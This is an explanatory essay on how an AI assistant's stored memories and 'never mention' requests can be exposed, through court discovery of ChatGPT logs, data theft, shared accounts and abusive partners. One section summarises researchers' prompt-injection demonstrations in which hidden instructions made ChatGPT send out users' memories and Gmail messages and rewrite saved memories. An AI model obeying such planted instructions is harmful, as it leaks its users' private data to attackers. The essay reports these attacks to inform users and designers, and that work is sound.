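No leak is known to have exposed never-mention instructions. That is weak reassurance, because reports usually describe a leak's most alarming contents, such as requests for help with suicide, and nobody has published a search for requests like Joanne's. Users type these instructions into a chat, so the 300 million messages at Chat & Ask AI very likely included some.

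### Memories sent out by the assistant itself

An outsider may be able to steal a user's data by tricking the assistant into revealing it, without breaking into a database. A web page or document can contain text that the model treats as instructions from its user, which security researchers call prompt injection. An assistant with memory is an attractive target because it has private information about the user and can often communicate with the outside world.

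Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) described seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT. The security firm showed that hidden instructions could make ChatGPT send out private information, and warned that users' memories and chat histories were at risk. Some of the attacks worked when the user simply asked an ordinary question. The instructions could also change ChatGPT's saved memories so that the leak continued in later conversations. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, but several of the attacks still worked on ChatGPT 5 when Tenable published them in November 2025.

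Claude had a weakness of this kind too. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a gap in the protection that is supposed to stop Claude from passing memories of past chats to a website. In a demonstration by the security firm Check Point, ChatGPT fetched a victim's messages from a connected Gmail account and delivered them to an attacker using a different account. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI has blocked that method. If Joanne had been the victim, the messages could have included the one from her clinic.

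These were researchers' demonstrations, not thefts from real users. A suppression record is still more exposed to this kind of attack than the chat it came from, because the record is already in the model's context when a conversation starts, while the model may have to search for the March chat. A single sentence is also easier to extract than pages of conversation.

OpenAI has responded with an optional security setting, which its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents as protection for users at higher risk. The setting limits the connections through which data could leave, but hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT and influence its replies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* adds that the setting does not affect memory, so Joanne's note would remain stored. With it on, she would lose some features,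 including live web browsing, and she may not think of herself as a likely target.

### The extortion of Vastaamo's patients

In November 2018 Julius Kivimäki broke into the systems of Vastaamo, Finland's largest psychotherapy provider, and later used its therapy notes for blackmail. The case is the clearest evidence of what a thief might do with intimate notes.

In October 2020, almost two years after the break-in, Kivimäki demanded 40 bitcoins from Vastaamo and threatened to publish 100 patients' records a day. Krebs on Security (2024) estimated the demand at about €450,000 at the time, while prosecutors put it at around €370,000. When the company refused, he began publishing records and wrote to patients, asking for €200 or €500 each.

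The BBC's *Hacker jailed for blackmailing therapy patients* reports that the hacker stole the notes of 33,000 people and that at least one suicide has been linked to the case. About 22,000 people told the police they had received demands. About 20 paid, according to prosecutors cited by SecurityWeek. Vastaamo declared bankruptcy in 2021.

In April 2024 a district court sentenced Kivimäki to six years and three months in prison. Dark Reading's *Hacker sentenced after years of extorting psychotherapy patients* lists 9,231 counts of spreading private information, 20,745 of attempted aggravated blackmail and 20 of completed blackmail. An appeal court released him while it heard his case, then sentenced him to nearly seven years. Finland's Supreme Court left that sentence in place, but by then he was missing. The Record reports that police issued a wanted notice and that his lawyer believes he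 is outside Finland.

Twenty payments of €500 would come to €10,000. The crime did enormous harm for very little money, so low profits wouldn't necessarily protect the users of an AI assistant. If someone copied Joanne's stored memory in April, deleting the note in June would not affect the copy, and she too might not learn of the theft until years later.

Like a therapist's note, a saved memory is an account of what a person disclosed, written by the party they disclosed it to. Kivimäki could also contact the patients. A thief with Joanne's note would need her email address or some other way to find her, which a leak of account data could easily include. But a model's note is less believable than a therapist's. Joanne could say that the assistant made it up or confused her with her sister, and people who know how often models make mistakes might believe her.

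Kivimäki had no simple way to tell which patients most feared exposure, but a blackmailer could get a hint from Joanne's note. It is unknown whether such hints would lead more people to pay. Judging by the Vastaamo figures, most would probably still refuse.

### A year of chats compared with one line

A thief who took everything in Joanne's account would gain little from the note except a quicker way to learn of her miscarriage. A year of chats would also show where she works, and might include her letter to human resources and her worries about telling her sister.

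Removing her name from the chats might not help much. Risky Bulletin's *LLMs can deanonymize internet users based on their past comments* quotes researchers who found that language models can automate identifying people from ordinary text they wrote under a pseudonym. A year of conversations with an assistant would give a model plenty of text to use, whereas the note alone could describe very many people.

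Models also make it cheaper to find secrets in a large collection of chats, so labels on those secrets are worth less to a thief. At the rate Garimella paid (under $10 for 12,112 memories), sorting 3,000 messages, perhaps a year's worth for a frequent user, would cost up to $2.50. Kivimäki's demands brought in less than €0.50 for each person who reported one. A blackmailer who had to pay for a model to read everyone's chats could therefore lose money, while a text search for "does not want it mentioned" costs practically nothing. The comparison is rough, since prices keep falling and messages vary in length. A search for "miscarriage" also costs practically nothing, so the label helps a thief most with secrets they wouldn't think to search for.

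The note adds much more when the thief has only part of the account, as this table shows for Joanne.

| What the thief has | What it reveals without the note | What the note adds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole account | The miscarriage in detail, and probably who she is | A quick way to find it, and her wish for silence |
| The whole account, after she deleted the March chat | A pregnancy in January, and hints that it ended | A plain statement of what happened |
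| Only the saved memories | Her name, job and food preferences | The miscarriage and her wish for silence |
| A few weeks of logs from September | Recent questions | An event from six months earlier, if the logs include memories |
| The note alone, with no account details | Nothing | A miscarriage that the thief can't connect to anyone |

The second row is the most troubling because Joanne would have deleted the chat to protect herself, but the note would remain as the only explicit record.

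The last row would look different for a note that names an abuser, since the name could lead a thief to the user.

### What encryption at rest can and can't do

Encryption at rest means storing data in a form that can't be read without a key. Somebody who steals a disk from a data centre or finds a lost backup can't read Joanne's note unless they also have the key. The protection is worth having, particularly for backups, which can hold data she has already deleted.

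However, the assistant can't follow an instruction it can't read, so the operator's software has to decrypt the note whenever it includes it in a chat. It will also decrypt the note for an intruder who reaches the data through that software. DeepSeek's database returned readable text to anyone who queried it, and would have done so even if the disk had been encrypted. Encryption also wouldn't protect the note from someone who logs in with a stolen password, or from hidden instructions that work through the assistant.

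Malware on the user's own device may steal the key along with the data. The files stolen from the OpenClaw user included a private key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* reports that this key could apparently have given the thief access to encrypted logs.

A thief can also read a message before anyone stores it. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes a test in which the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique fake secrets, such as a working key to an empty cloud account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these secrets, so any attempt to use one showed that someone had read the prompt containing it.

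Attackers used secrets from prompts sent to three companies that run AI models, none of which knew about the theft until Dragos told them. In the largest incident, they stole every prompt Dragos had sent to one company during a few short periods in late October. Some of those prompts had been rejected before a model processed them, so Dragos believes the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. In the other two incidents, some of the stolen prompts carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the company from storing them. Neither that setting nor encryption at rest protects prompts that an attacker copies as they arrive.

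The setting also works only if the company keeps its promise. Dragos found that an unnamed AI lab in China had opened secret links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked with this setting or a similar one. Someone shared one of the links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it.

These attackers wanted passwords and cloud accounts, not records of miscarriages. But the test shows a risk for anyone who uses an app like Chat & Ask AI, which sends messages on to another company's model. If such an app had a memory feature, it would have to send Joanne's note along with her messages. The app might send the March chat only in March, but it would send the note every time she started a new conversation. Encrypting the note with a key that only she holds would better protect the stored copy, but the app would still have to send the model a readable copy.

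## Court orders for ChatGPT logs and personal chat records

Courts can order a company to hand over stored chats and to keep chats that its users have deleted. OpenAI has received both kinds of order in a copyright case to which its users are not parties.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers and authors brought similar cases. They allege that OpenAI copied their work to train its models. The news publishers also allege that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their articles. Any evidence of that would be in users' conversations, so the publishers requested those conversations in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when parties must hand over relevant records.

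### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted and to store them separately. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* notes that this included temporary chats and the replies that paying customers received through their own software, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Someone who deleted a chat about a miscarriage that June would have expected it gone by the end of July, but the order required OpenAI to keep it.

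OpenAI complained that the order made its users give up privacy protections the company had "painstakingly put in place" (Bradbury, 2026, *Your AI chats could be used in court*). The order also applied to data that the company had agreed to delete under the GDPR and California's privacy laws.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that Judge Wang approved in October. It could then return to its usual deletion schedule but had to keep the chats it had already set aside.

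The number of chats OpenAI kept is disputed. In July 2026, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had taken no steps to comply with the order and had kept deleting logs after it was issued. This is one side's account, and the public version redacts much of the testimony behind it. If the allegations are true, people who deleted chats that summer can't tell whether OpenAI still has them.

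### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million. They then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed, but reserved the right to ask for more. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search this sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers wanted the whole sample, and Judge Wang agreed with them in November and, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports, refused to reconsider in December.

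In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) relied on the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. The rest would include intimate letters to partners and questions about immigration status. OpenAI also cited a 2021 case about the weight-loss app Noom, in which a judge ordered a search for relevant chats first so that the other side would not see the private messages of users unconnected to the dispute.

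District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 5 January 2026. He wrote that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Conversations that don't reproduce an article could still matter because OpenAI argues that its use of the publishers' work is fair use, a defence that depends partly on whether ChatGPT's replies compete with the originals. Judge Stein also held that Judge Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive method, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

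The court relied on three privacy safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use what they receive.

The smaller sample lowers the chance that any one conversation is included, but it doesn't help people whose conversations were picked. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) puts the sample at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs. If OpenAI had picked conversations independently at that rate, someone with 100 of them would have had about a 39% chance that at least one was included. If there were at least ten billion logs, the sample would be at most 0.2% of them, and that person's chance would be at most 18%.

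The protective order is more useful to users. Belanger (2026) explains in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers' side can search the logs but can't copy or print irrelevant material. A lawyer who came across a request about a miscarriage would have no lawful use for it. But the order can't prevent theft, and producing the logs creates another copy that could be stolen.

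OpenAI had compared the logs to the thousands of wiretapped phone calls from an earlier case, in which an appeals court had protected the irrelevant calls. Judge Stein saw a difference because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That description fits Joanne's typed request reasonably well, but it is less convincing for saved memories in general, because Dash and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries they studied without being asked.

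On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Judge Wang told the two sides to agree on a way to de-identify these logs too, according to a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases. In May, OpenAI responded that the publishers had been able to inspect the larger collection since April 2025. The publishers call this implausible because OpenAI had spent months opposing production of that collection on privacy grounds.

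The publishers' July motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of logs. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

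### Whether the logs contained saved memories

It is not publicly known whether any of these logs contain saved memories or other suppression records. Public accounts describe the logs as users' prompts and ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI began testing saved memories only in February 2024, so earlier logs cannot contain them. Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) gives the period that the 20 million logs cover.

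| Collection | Date of the conversations | Could it include saved memories? |
|---|---|---|
| 78 million logs | June 2023 or earlier | No, the feature didn't exist yet |
| 10 million logs | Before OpenAI's filter; exact dates not public | Unknown |
| 20 million logs | December 2022 to November 2024 | Possibly, in those from February 2024 onwards |
| Chats kept under the preservation order | Any date, if due for deletion between May and September 2025 | Possibly |

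The data users donated to Dash and colleagues included the messages that ChatGPT's "bio" tool produced when it saved a memory. OpenAI's internal logs may well contain the same messages, but the copies given to the publishers might leave them out. OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, so even the publishers may find it hard to check whether their copies include these messages.

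The logs could contain a never-mention instruction even if no memory was saved, because the user types it as a prompt. If Joanne had written "Don't mention my miscarriage" in March 2024, it could be in one of the 20 million conversations. She wrote it in March 2026, too late for any of these collections, and the "Don't mention this again" option is even newer.

### What remains after the names are removed

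De-identification is the safeguard that matters most for a request like Joanne's. Suppose she had typed this invented message in March 2024:

> I'm Joanne Daly and I do the books for Tern Kayaks in Galway. Don't ever mention my miscarriage on 3 March, or my ex, Stan Hale, who coaches the under-12s at Westgate Rovers.

With the names, place and date removed, it becomes:

> I'm [name] and I do the books for [company] in [place]. Don't ever mention my miscarriage on [date], or my ex, [name], who coaches the under-12s at [club].

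After de-identification, a stranger could no longer look her up, but the message still shows that a bookkeeper had a miscarriage, has a former partner who coaches children, and doesn't want to hear about either. De-identification usually removes only the details that show whom a fact is about, so the word "miscarriage" stays in.

The removal works better for Stan. Someone who searches the logs for his full name will no longer find the request, and a reader who doesn't know the couple can't tell whom she wants to avoid.

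How well it protects Joanne depends on what the reader already knows. Imagine a country of five million people in which one person in 400 is a bookkeeper, one bookkeeper in 50 works for a watersports company, and one in four of those has an ex who coaches children. If these details are independent of each other, the number of people who fit all three is

5,000,000 × 1/400 × 1/50 × 1/4 ≈ 62.

In a city of 80,000 people, the same calculation gives 1. The shares are invented, but they show why removing the place helps against strangers. It doesn't help against Joanne's colleagues, who know where she lives and what the company sells. Deleting the company's name keeps the kayaks out of this message, but they could easily come up later in the conversation. Her colleagues could recognise her from such ordinary details and then learn about the miscarriage.

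OpenAI made a similar argument to the court, citing a 2006 case in which the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names. Two Times reporters identified one of the users. AOL had grouped each person's searches under a number, which gave the reporters much more to work with than a single conversation would. The publishers' sample would carry a similar risk if something in it linked conversations by the same user.

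Heavier redaction can reduce the risk, but it also removes information the other side needs. The sample OpenAI first produced in December 2025 contained over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Judge Wang counted 15.4 million logs, which means each had more than 1,200 redactions on average, and called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, but the publishers complain that it still hides some of their own names and web domains.

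To keep Joanne's colleagues from recognizing her, OpenAI would also have to remove "do the books", "under-12s" and any similar clue elsewhere in the chat. Removing the word "miscarriage" would be simpler and wouldn't hurt a newspaper's copyright case. But doing this across millions of conversations would require software to find every sensitive fact, including those that people describe only as "what happened".

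### Two civil cases about one person's chats

The publishers in the copyright case have no interest in identifying the millions of people it involves, but in other cases somebody wants to know what one particular person told an assistant.

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, The Washington Post, 2026) reports 12 US court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs, found by searching public records and local news. The real number is probably higher, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they obtain.

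A teenager identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, arguing that their apps had caused social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In October 2024, he had told ChatGPT that his father expected a million-dollar settlement. His father had wondered what would make him happy if that didn't, and R.K.C. asked ChatGPT what his father meant. This private question became part of the public record. R.K.C. later settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta. One of his lawyers said the logs had "no bearing" on how the case was resolved.

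In Michigan, a company sued a tire salesman who had left for a competitor, accusing him of soliciting its customers. He denied having signed a noncompete agreement, and his own lawyer offered a complete search of his devices to show that he had nothing to hide. The search showed that, after the lawsuit began, he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted and whether a subpoena would change that. In August 2026 the judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information, and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees.

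The two cases show how lawyers can use a passing remark to an assistant in a dispute about something else. Neither depended on a saved memory or a never-mention instruction, nor did any other case Waldvogel and De Vynck describe.

### Who hands over the chats

The company that runs the assistant doesn't always have to be involved. In the United States, chats can reach a court in several ways:

| Route | Who supplies the chats | Who can object beforehand |
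|---|---|---|
| Warrant or subpoena served on the AI company | The company | The company; the user may not find out in time |
| Police search of a phone or laptop | The user, by agreeing, or the police, with a warrant | The user can refuse to agree, but can't refuse a warrant |
| Discovery request to a person in a lawsuit | That person, usually through a lawyer | That person's lawyer |
| Discovery from an AI company that is itself being sued | The company | The company, as in the copyright case |

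TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) notes that companies also report users to law enforcement themselves. OpenAI, for example, contacted the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to attack his ex-girlfriend.

To get a search warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. A subpoena, a formal demand for records, usually requires less justification. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and law enforcement in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

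More often, police ask to search a person's phone, and most people agree, Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post. In Missouri, a student let police look through his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had damaged several cars. An officer with Joanne's unlocked phone could open her memory settings in a few taps.

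In a civil case, the other side would normally ask Joanne herself for her chat logs. US federal rules let a party request documents that its opponent possesses or controls, and Joanne can download an export of her data. The Stored Communications Act generally stops email providers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, but courts have not settled how far it covers chats with an AI assistant.

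A request to Joanne gives her more protection than a warrant served on OpenAI. Her lawyer can object that the request is too broad, remove irrelevant chats before handing anything over, and ask for a protective order that keeps the rest from her colleagues. But she has to search the chats or pay somebody to do it, and she will read about March again in the process.

### Relevance and privilege

Under the federal rules, a party can ask for information that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case, and not privileged. Joanne's miscarriage would normally be irrelevant if she sued her employer over unpaid overtime, but central if she claimed that the company had cut her hours because she took time off after the miscarriage, or that its treatment of her had caused her depression. Similarly, R.K.C. said the apps had harmed his mental health, which gave the companies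 a reason to look for other causes of his unhappiness.

Privilege protects certain confidential conversations even when they are relevant to a case. US federal courts recognise it for conversations with a lawyer or a psychotherapist. What Joanne told her therapist about March would usually be protected, unless she made her mental health part of the case. The Nation (2025) warned that people who use a chatbot as a therapist don't get this protection.

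A federal judge in New York applied the lawyers' version of the rule to an AI assistant in United States v. Heppner (2026). Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was under investigation for fraud and asked Claude about possible defence strategies. Investigators found the conversations on his devices under a search warrant. Heppner argued that they were privileged, but the judge ruled in February that they were not, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. Heppner was convicted in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

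The ruling leaves open whether the answer would be different if a lawyer had asked the client to use Claude. As one trial judge's decision, it does not bind other courts. Still, beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that lawyers were telling clients not to treat chatbots as trusted confidants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with AI deserve protection similar to those with doctors and lawyers. US law provides no such protection, and Laura Abelson, an evidence law professor, told the Post that courts are very unlikely to create it themselves.

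Someone in a lawsuit might tell an assistant, "Never mention that my lawyer thinks we'll lose." The assistant might then store a one-line summary of confidential legal advice. Privilege depends on confidentiality, so the other side could argue that the user waived the privilege by typing the advice into the assistant.

### Why a memory list is easy to request

Suppose Joanne sues her employer for cutting her hours, and its lawyers ask for everything she told ChatGPT that year. Her lawyer could object that this means reading thousands of messages about dinner and spreadsheets, a burden courts take into account. Her lawyer would find it much harder to resist a request for her saved memories on those grounds, since Garimella's participants had about 16 entries each, which might fit on one page.

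The lawyers could also use it as an index, looking for a line about her health, noting its date, and asking only for the chat from that day. A judge might well grant that request even after refusing to order the disclosure of a year of conversations.

The note would also help if the two sides agreed on search terms, as OpenAI had proposed in the copyright case. A search for "miscarriage" would find it at once, even though Joanne had mostly avoided the word in the chat.

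Her lawyer could fairly argue that the note proves little because a model wrote it and may have misunderstood her. But that argument concerns how much weight a judge or jury should give the note. Under the federal rules, a party can request information in discovery even if it would not be admissible at trial.

### Deleting the note when a lawsuit is likely

When Joanne opens her memory settings in June and finds the sentence about March, she would normally be free to delete it, but not if she is already planning to sue. In US federal courts, a person must preserve evidence once they know, or should know, that it may be relevant to a future lawsuit. This duty can apply before anyone has filed a lawsuit, and to individuals as well as companies.

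If Joanne deletes the note after that point, the consequences depend mainly on whether the information still exists elsewhere and why she deleted it. The federal rule on lost electronic records applies only if nobody can restore or replace them through further discovery, so she would be in less trouble if the March chat were still in her account. If the loss harms the other side, a court can order measures to repair the damage. If she meant to keep the information from her employer, the court can tell the jury to assume that it was unfavourable to her, or even dismiss her case. Wanting to avoid a painful reminder is an innocent reason, but she would have to persuade a judge that it was the real one.

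The record may also change without Joanne doing anything. ChatGPT's background process keeps revising its stored memories, and Claude's software can delete old entries on some workplace accounts. Companies that expect a lawsuit have to suspend such automatic deletion. Joanne can't suspend ChatGPT's revisions, so the safest course is to export her data as soon as she expects a dispute and give the file to her lawyer, although this creates another copy of the fact she wanted left alone.

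During a lawsuit, a never-mention instruction can reduce reminders without destroying evidence. Selecting "Don't mention this again" in June would be much easier to defend than deleting the March chat. However, the wording of a new instruction could still be used against the user. "Don't mention my miscarriage" has an obvious and sympathetic explanation. But if, after his former employer sued, the Michigan salesman had told ChatGPT never to mention his deleted email again, the company's lawyers would probably have quoted that too.

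## Shared accounts, parental controls and workplace exports

Joanne's partner, Mark, can read her ChatGPT history if he has her unlocked phone, while her employer may need a lawsuit to get it. Levy and Schneier (2020) cite a survey in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* in which 31% of participants admitted to looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. They argue that security designers plan for distant criminals and overlook the people at home. One review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security counted 29 kinds of attacker but found almost no mention of domestic abusers.

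### Asking the assistant what it remembers

Suppose Joanne hasn't told Mark about the miscarriage. He opens ChatGPT on her phone and types, "What do you remember about me?" OpenAI suggests this question as a way to review memory, but the model can't detect that someone else is typing. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies of assistants designed around one user that end up involving other people, explains that the standard chat format usually puts all human input under a single "user" role. "Me" therefore means Joanne, and the reply may mention the miscarriage.

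Mark could also open Settings, then Personalization, then Memory. He would probably find less there than a year ago, because ChatGPT's newer summary doesn't show specific entries by default, as *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) points out. If the account still offers the older list, he can switch to it from the same menu and, on some plans, search it. Asking ChatGPT may work better, since Jarin and colleagues learned more by questioning it than from its visible memory.

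If Mark asked his question in an ordinary chat, it would appear in Joanne's history, where she might notice it. He could avoid this by using a temporary chat, since ChatGPT lets whoever starts one choose whether it can use existing memories. Levy and Schneier, by contrast, recommend an "access trail" that tells people when somebody has looked at their data. In Norway, for example, salaries are public, but people can see who has looked theirs up.

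Locking the March chat with a PIN would hide that chat but not the memory. In *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users asked for a lock on the whole app that would also block questions about memories. One noted that multi-factor authentication protects the login but not a phone on which the app is already open.

Many people share an account on purpose. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people who did so, mostly with ChatGPT, and interviewed 36. One interviewee knew of ten users on the account, and a few didn't know how many there were. The researchers recruited in Korea and excluded people who didn't share, so the study doesn't show how common sharing is. They argue that a shared chat history is more revealing than a Netflix history because it preserves how people think, reason and feel. Their participants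 mostly relied on unspoken rules, such as not reading each other's chats. This rule is hard to enforce because checking whether someone has broken it can mean opening the chats it protects.

On a shared account, memory weakens a rule against reading each other's chats, even when everyone follows it. If Mark never opens Joanne's chats, the assistant can still draw on what she told it when he asks for help with a birthday card. Her never-mention instruction would also apply to him, so if he asked how to comfort a friend who has lost a pregnancy, he might get a strangely evasive answer.

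Sometimes people share an account with strangers. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a study in Saudi Arabia, describes people who bought shared ChatGPT subscriptions through advertisements on X and from online shops, then found earlier users' intimate information in the shared histories. Participants reported medical records, personal photographs and family messages. The buyers didn't know whose information they were reading, which gave the earlier users some protection that Joanne doesn't have with Mark.

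### When an abuser can open the account

For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups in New York with 39 survivors of partner abuse and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors. They call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone who gets into the victim's account or device as an authorised user and does harm through the normal screens. An abuser who reads the memory page of a victim's AI assistant fits this description.

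Abusers rarely have difficulty getting into a victim's accounts or devices. In the study, 28 participants described victims who had shared their passwords while the relationship was still good. When it turned bad, abusers made threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house." Another 20 described abusers who had paid for the victim's devices. People who live together can also get past stronger protections. Levy and Schneier mention a woman who unlocked her husband's phone by placing his finger on the reader while he slept.

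In a case close to the problem with suppression records, one survivor had kept a journal on her device about altercations with her abuser. He told her the device needed an update, forced the password out of her and deleted the journal. Nine survivors said their abusers had found and deleted evidence they had collected. The researchers recruited through support centres and held the interviews years before assistants had memories, so the interviews are no basis for estimating how often abusers read an assistant's notes today.

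Survivors of domestic violence confide in chatbots. *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025) gives examples of what they might ask, such as how to get a restraining order and whether an abuser can see their phone records. Torek works for the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), which says in *For Technologists* that two in five women and one in four men in the country have experienced partner violence. A company that designs a memory page for the general public is therefore designing it for many survivors and their abusers.

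Maria, another fictional user, has left her husband, Paul, and is staying with her sister. ChatGPT keeps suggesting meals that Paul would like, because she used to cook for him. She types, "Never bring up my abuser's name. It's Paul." She has forgotten that the tablet she left behind is still logged in to her account. Paul picks it up and finds this invented entry:

> The user's abuser is called Paul. Do not mention this name.

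Paul already knows what he did, but he learns from the entry that Maria now calls it abuse and has said so to an AI assistant. He may wonder whether she has also told the police or a lawyer, and he can search her chats to find out. The entry is short and she only wanted better dinner suggestions, but that would make little difference.

Deleting the entry could put Maria in more danger. Levy and Schneier call this the "blank slate" problem and say that cutting off an abuser's access without a plausible innocent explanation may be the worst thing a victim can do. Changing a setting can be a "tell" that she no longer trusts him. Advocates sometimes advise victims to leave an abuser's digital access alone because removing it can lead to other forms of abuse.

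| What Maria does | What Paul can still find | What he might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the entry alone | The entry and the chat behind it | Nothing new |
| Deletes the entry | The chat in which she made the request | A missing line, if he had read it before |
| Deletes the entry and that chat | Any other chats about him | A missing line and a missing chat |
| Changes the password and logs out the tablet | Anything he has already copied | That he can't get in |
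| Opens a new account on a device he has never touched | Everything in the old account | Nothing, if she still uses the old account for recipes |

Even if Paul hasn't noticed a deletion yet, he may find it later. OpenAI says the controls for saved memories can include a version history on some plans and platforms, but it doesn't say whether that history shows deleted entries. If it does, Paul could read the entry after Maria has removed it, and would also learn that she had tried to hide it.

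Maria can check, without alerting Paul, whether the tablet is signed in. ChatGPT's "Active sessions" feature lists where an account is signed in. OpenAI made it available across ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is now rolling out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users*. Viewing the list changes nothing on Paul's side, but logging out the tablet does.

A locked chat would only partly help her. New messages in a locked chat don't personalise regular chats, so she could talk about Paul there without adding to the memory he can read. But a never-mention instruction typed there probably wouldn't apply in her regular chats either, which keep suggesting his favourite meals. He could also demand the PIN, as the abusers in the New York study demanded passwords.

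The Virginia Sexual and Domestic Violence Action Alliance's *Tech Safety and Privacy* advises people who fear monitoring to use a device that the other person has never accessed. If the assistant has memory, Maria also needs a new account, with an email address Paul doesn't know. If she signs in to her old account on her sister's laptop, everything she types there can appear on Paul's tablet.

The assistant might not tell her any of this. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites an expert review of four models' answers about abuse that involves technology. 60% of the responses lacked critical safety warnings, even though two of the models had been built to address partner violence. The paper also cites a count of 36 chatbots designed to address domestic violence, 16 of which had no privacy policy.

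NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* warns survivors that most AI tools quietly store what people tell them and sometimes share it, but leaves it to survivors to decide whether to use one. Wong (2026), in slides for the Canadian project Tech Safety Canada, takes the same position and treats access to technology as a survivor's right. That seems sensible, because someone whose partner watches her calls may have few other places to ask a question. No assistant offers the confidentiality an advocate does, though. Torek explains that victim services that receive US federal funding can't share identifying information about a survivor without her informed, written consent.

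### What a parent can see

OpenAI lets a parent or guardian link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and manage some of its settings, including memory. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the memory setting is a switch labelled "Reference saved memories" that controls whether ChatGPT may use saved memories to personalise its replies. Linking doesn't give the parent access to the teenager's conversations or chat history. OpenAI doesn't separately mention the text of saved memories, but it describes no screen where a parent could read them.

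Suppose Sean, who is 15, asks ChatGPT not to mention his boyfriend, and his mother then turns memory off through parental controls. According to OpenAI's general description of the setting, ChatGPT also stops drawing on his past chats. Sean's request may stop working, but ChatGPT is also unlikely to bring up the boyfriend in a new chat. If his mother later turns memory back on, ChatGPT could pick up information about the boyfriend from old chats without also picking up the request not to mention him. Sean can see whether memory is on but can't change the setting himself.

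His mother could learn about some other subjects without opening anything. OpenAI may notify a linked parent when trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm, or signs of disordered eating that could indicate a health problem. The notification can briefly describe the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation. If Sean had written "never mention my eating disorder again" in a conversation that reviewers found worrying, his mother could learn about the disorder without seeing that sentence. The instruction is addressed to the assistant, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it would hold back a safety notification, which is probably the right choice when a child is in danger.

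Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does it. Sean therefore has a milder form of Maria's difficulty, because if he unlinks the accounts to get more control, his parent will find out that he wanted it.

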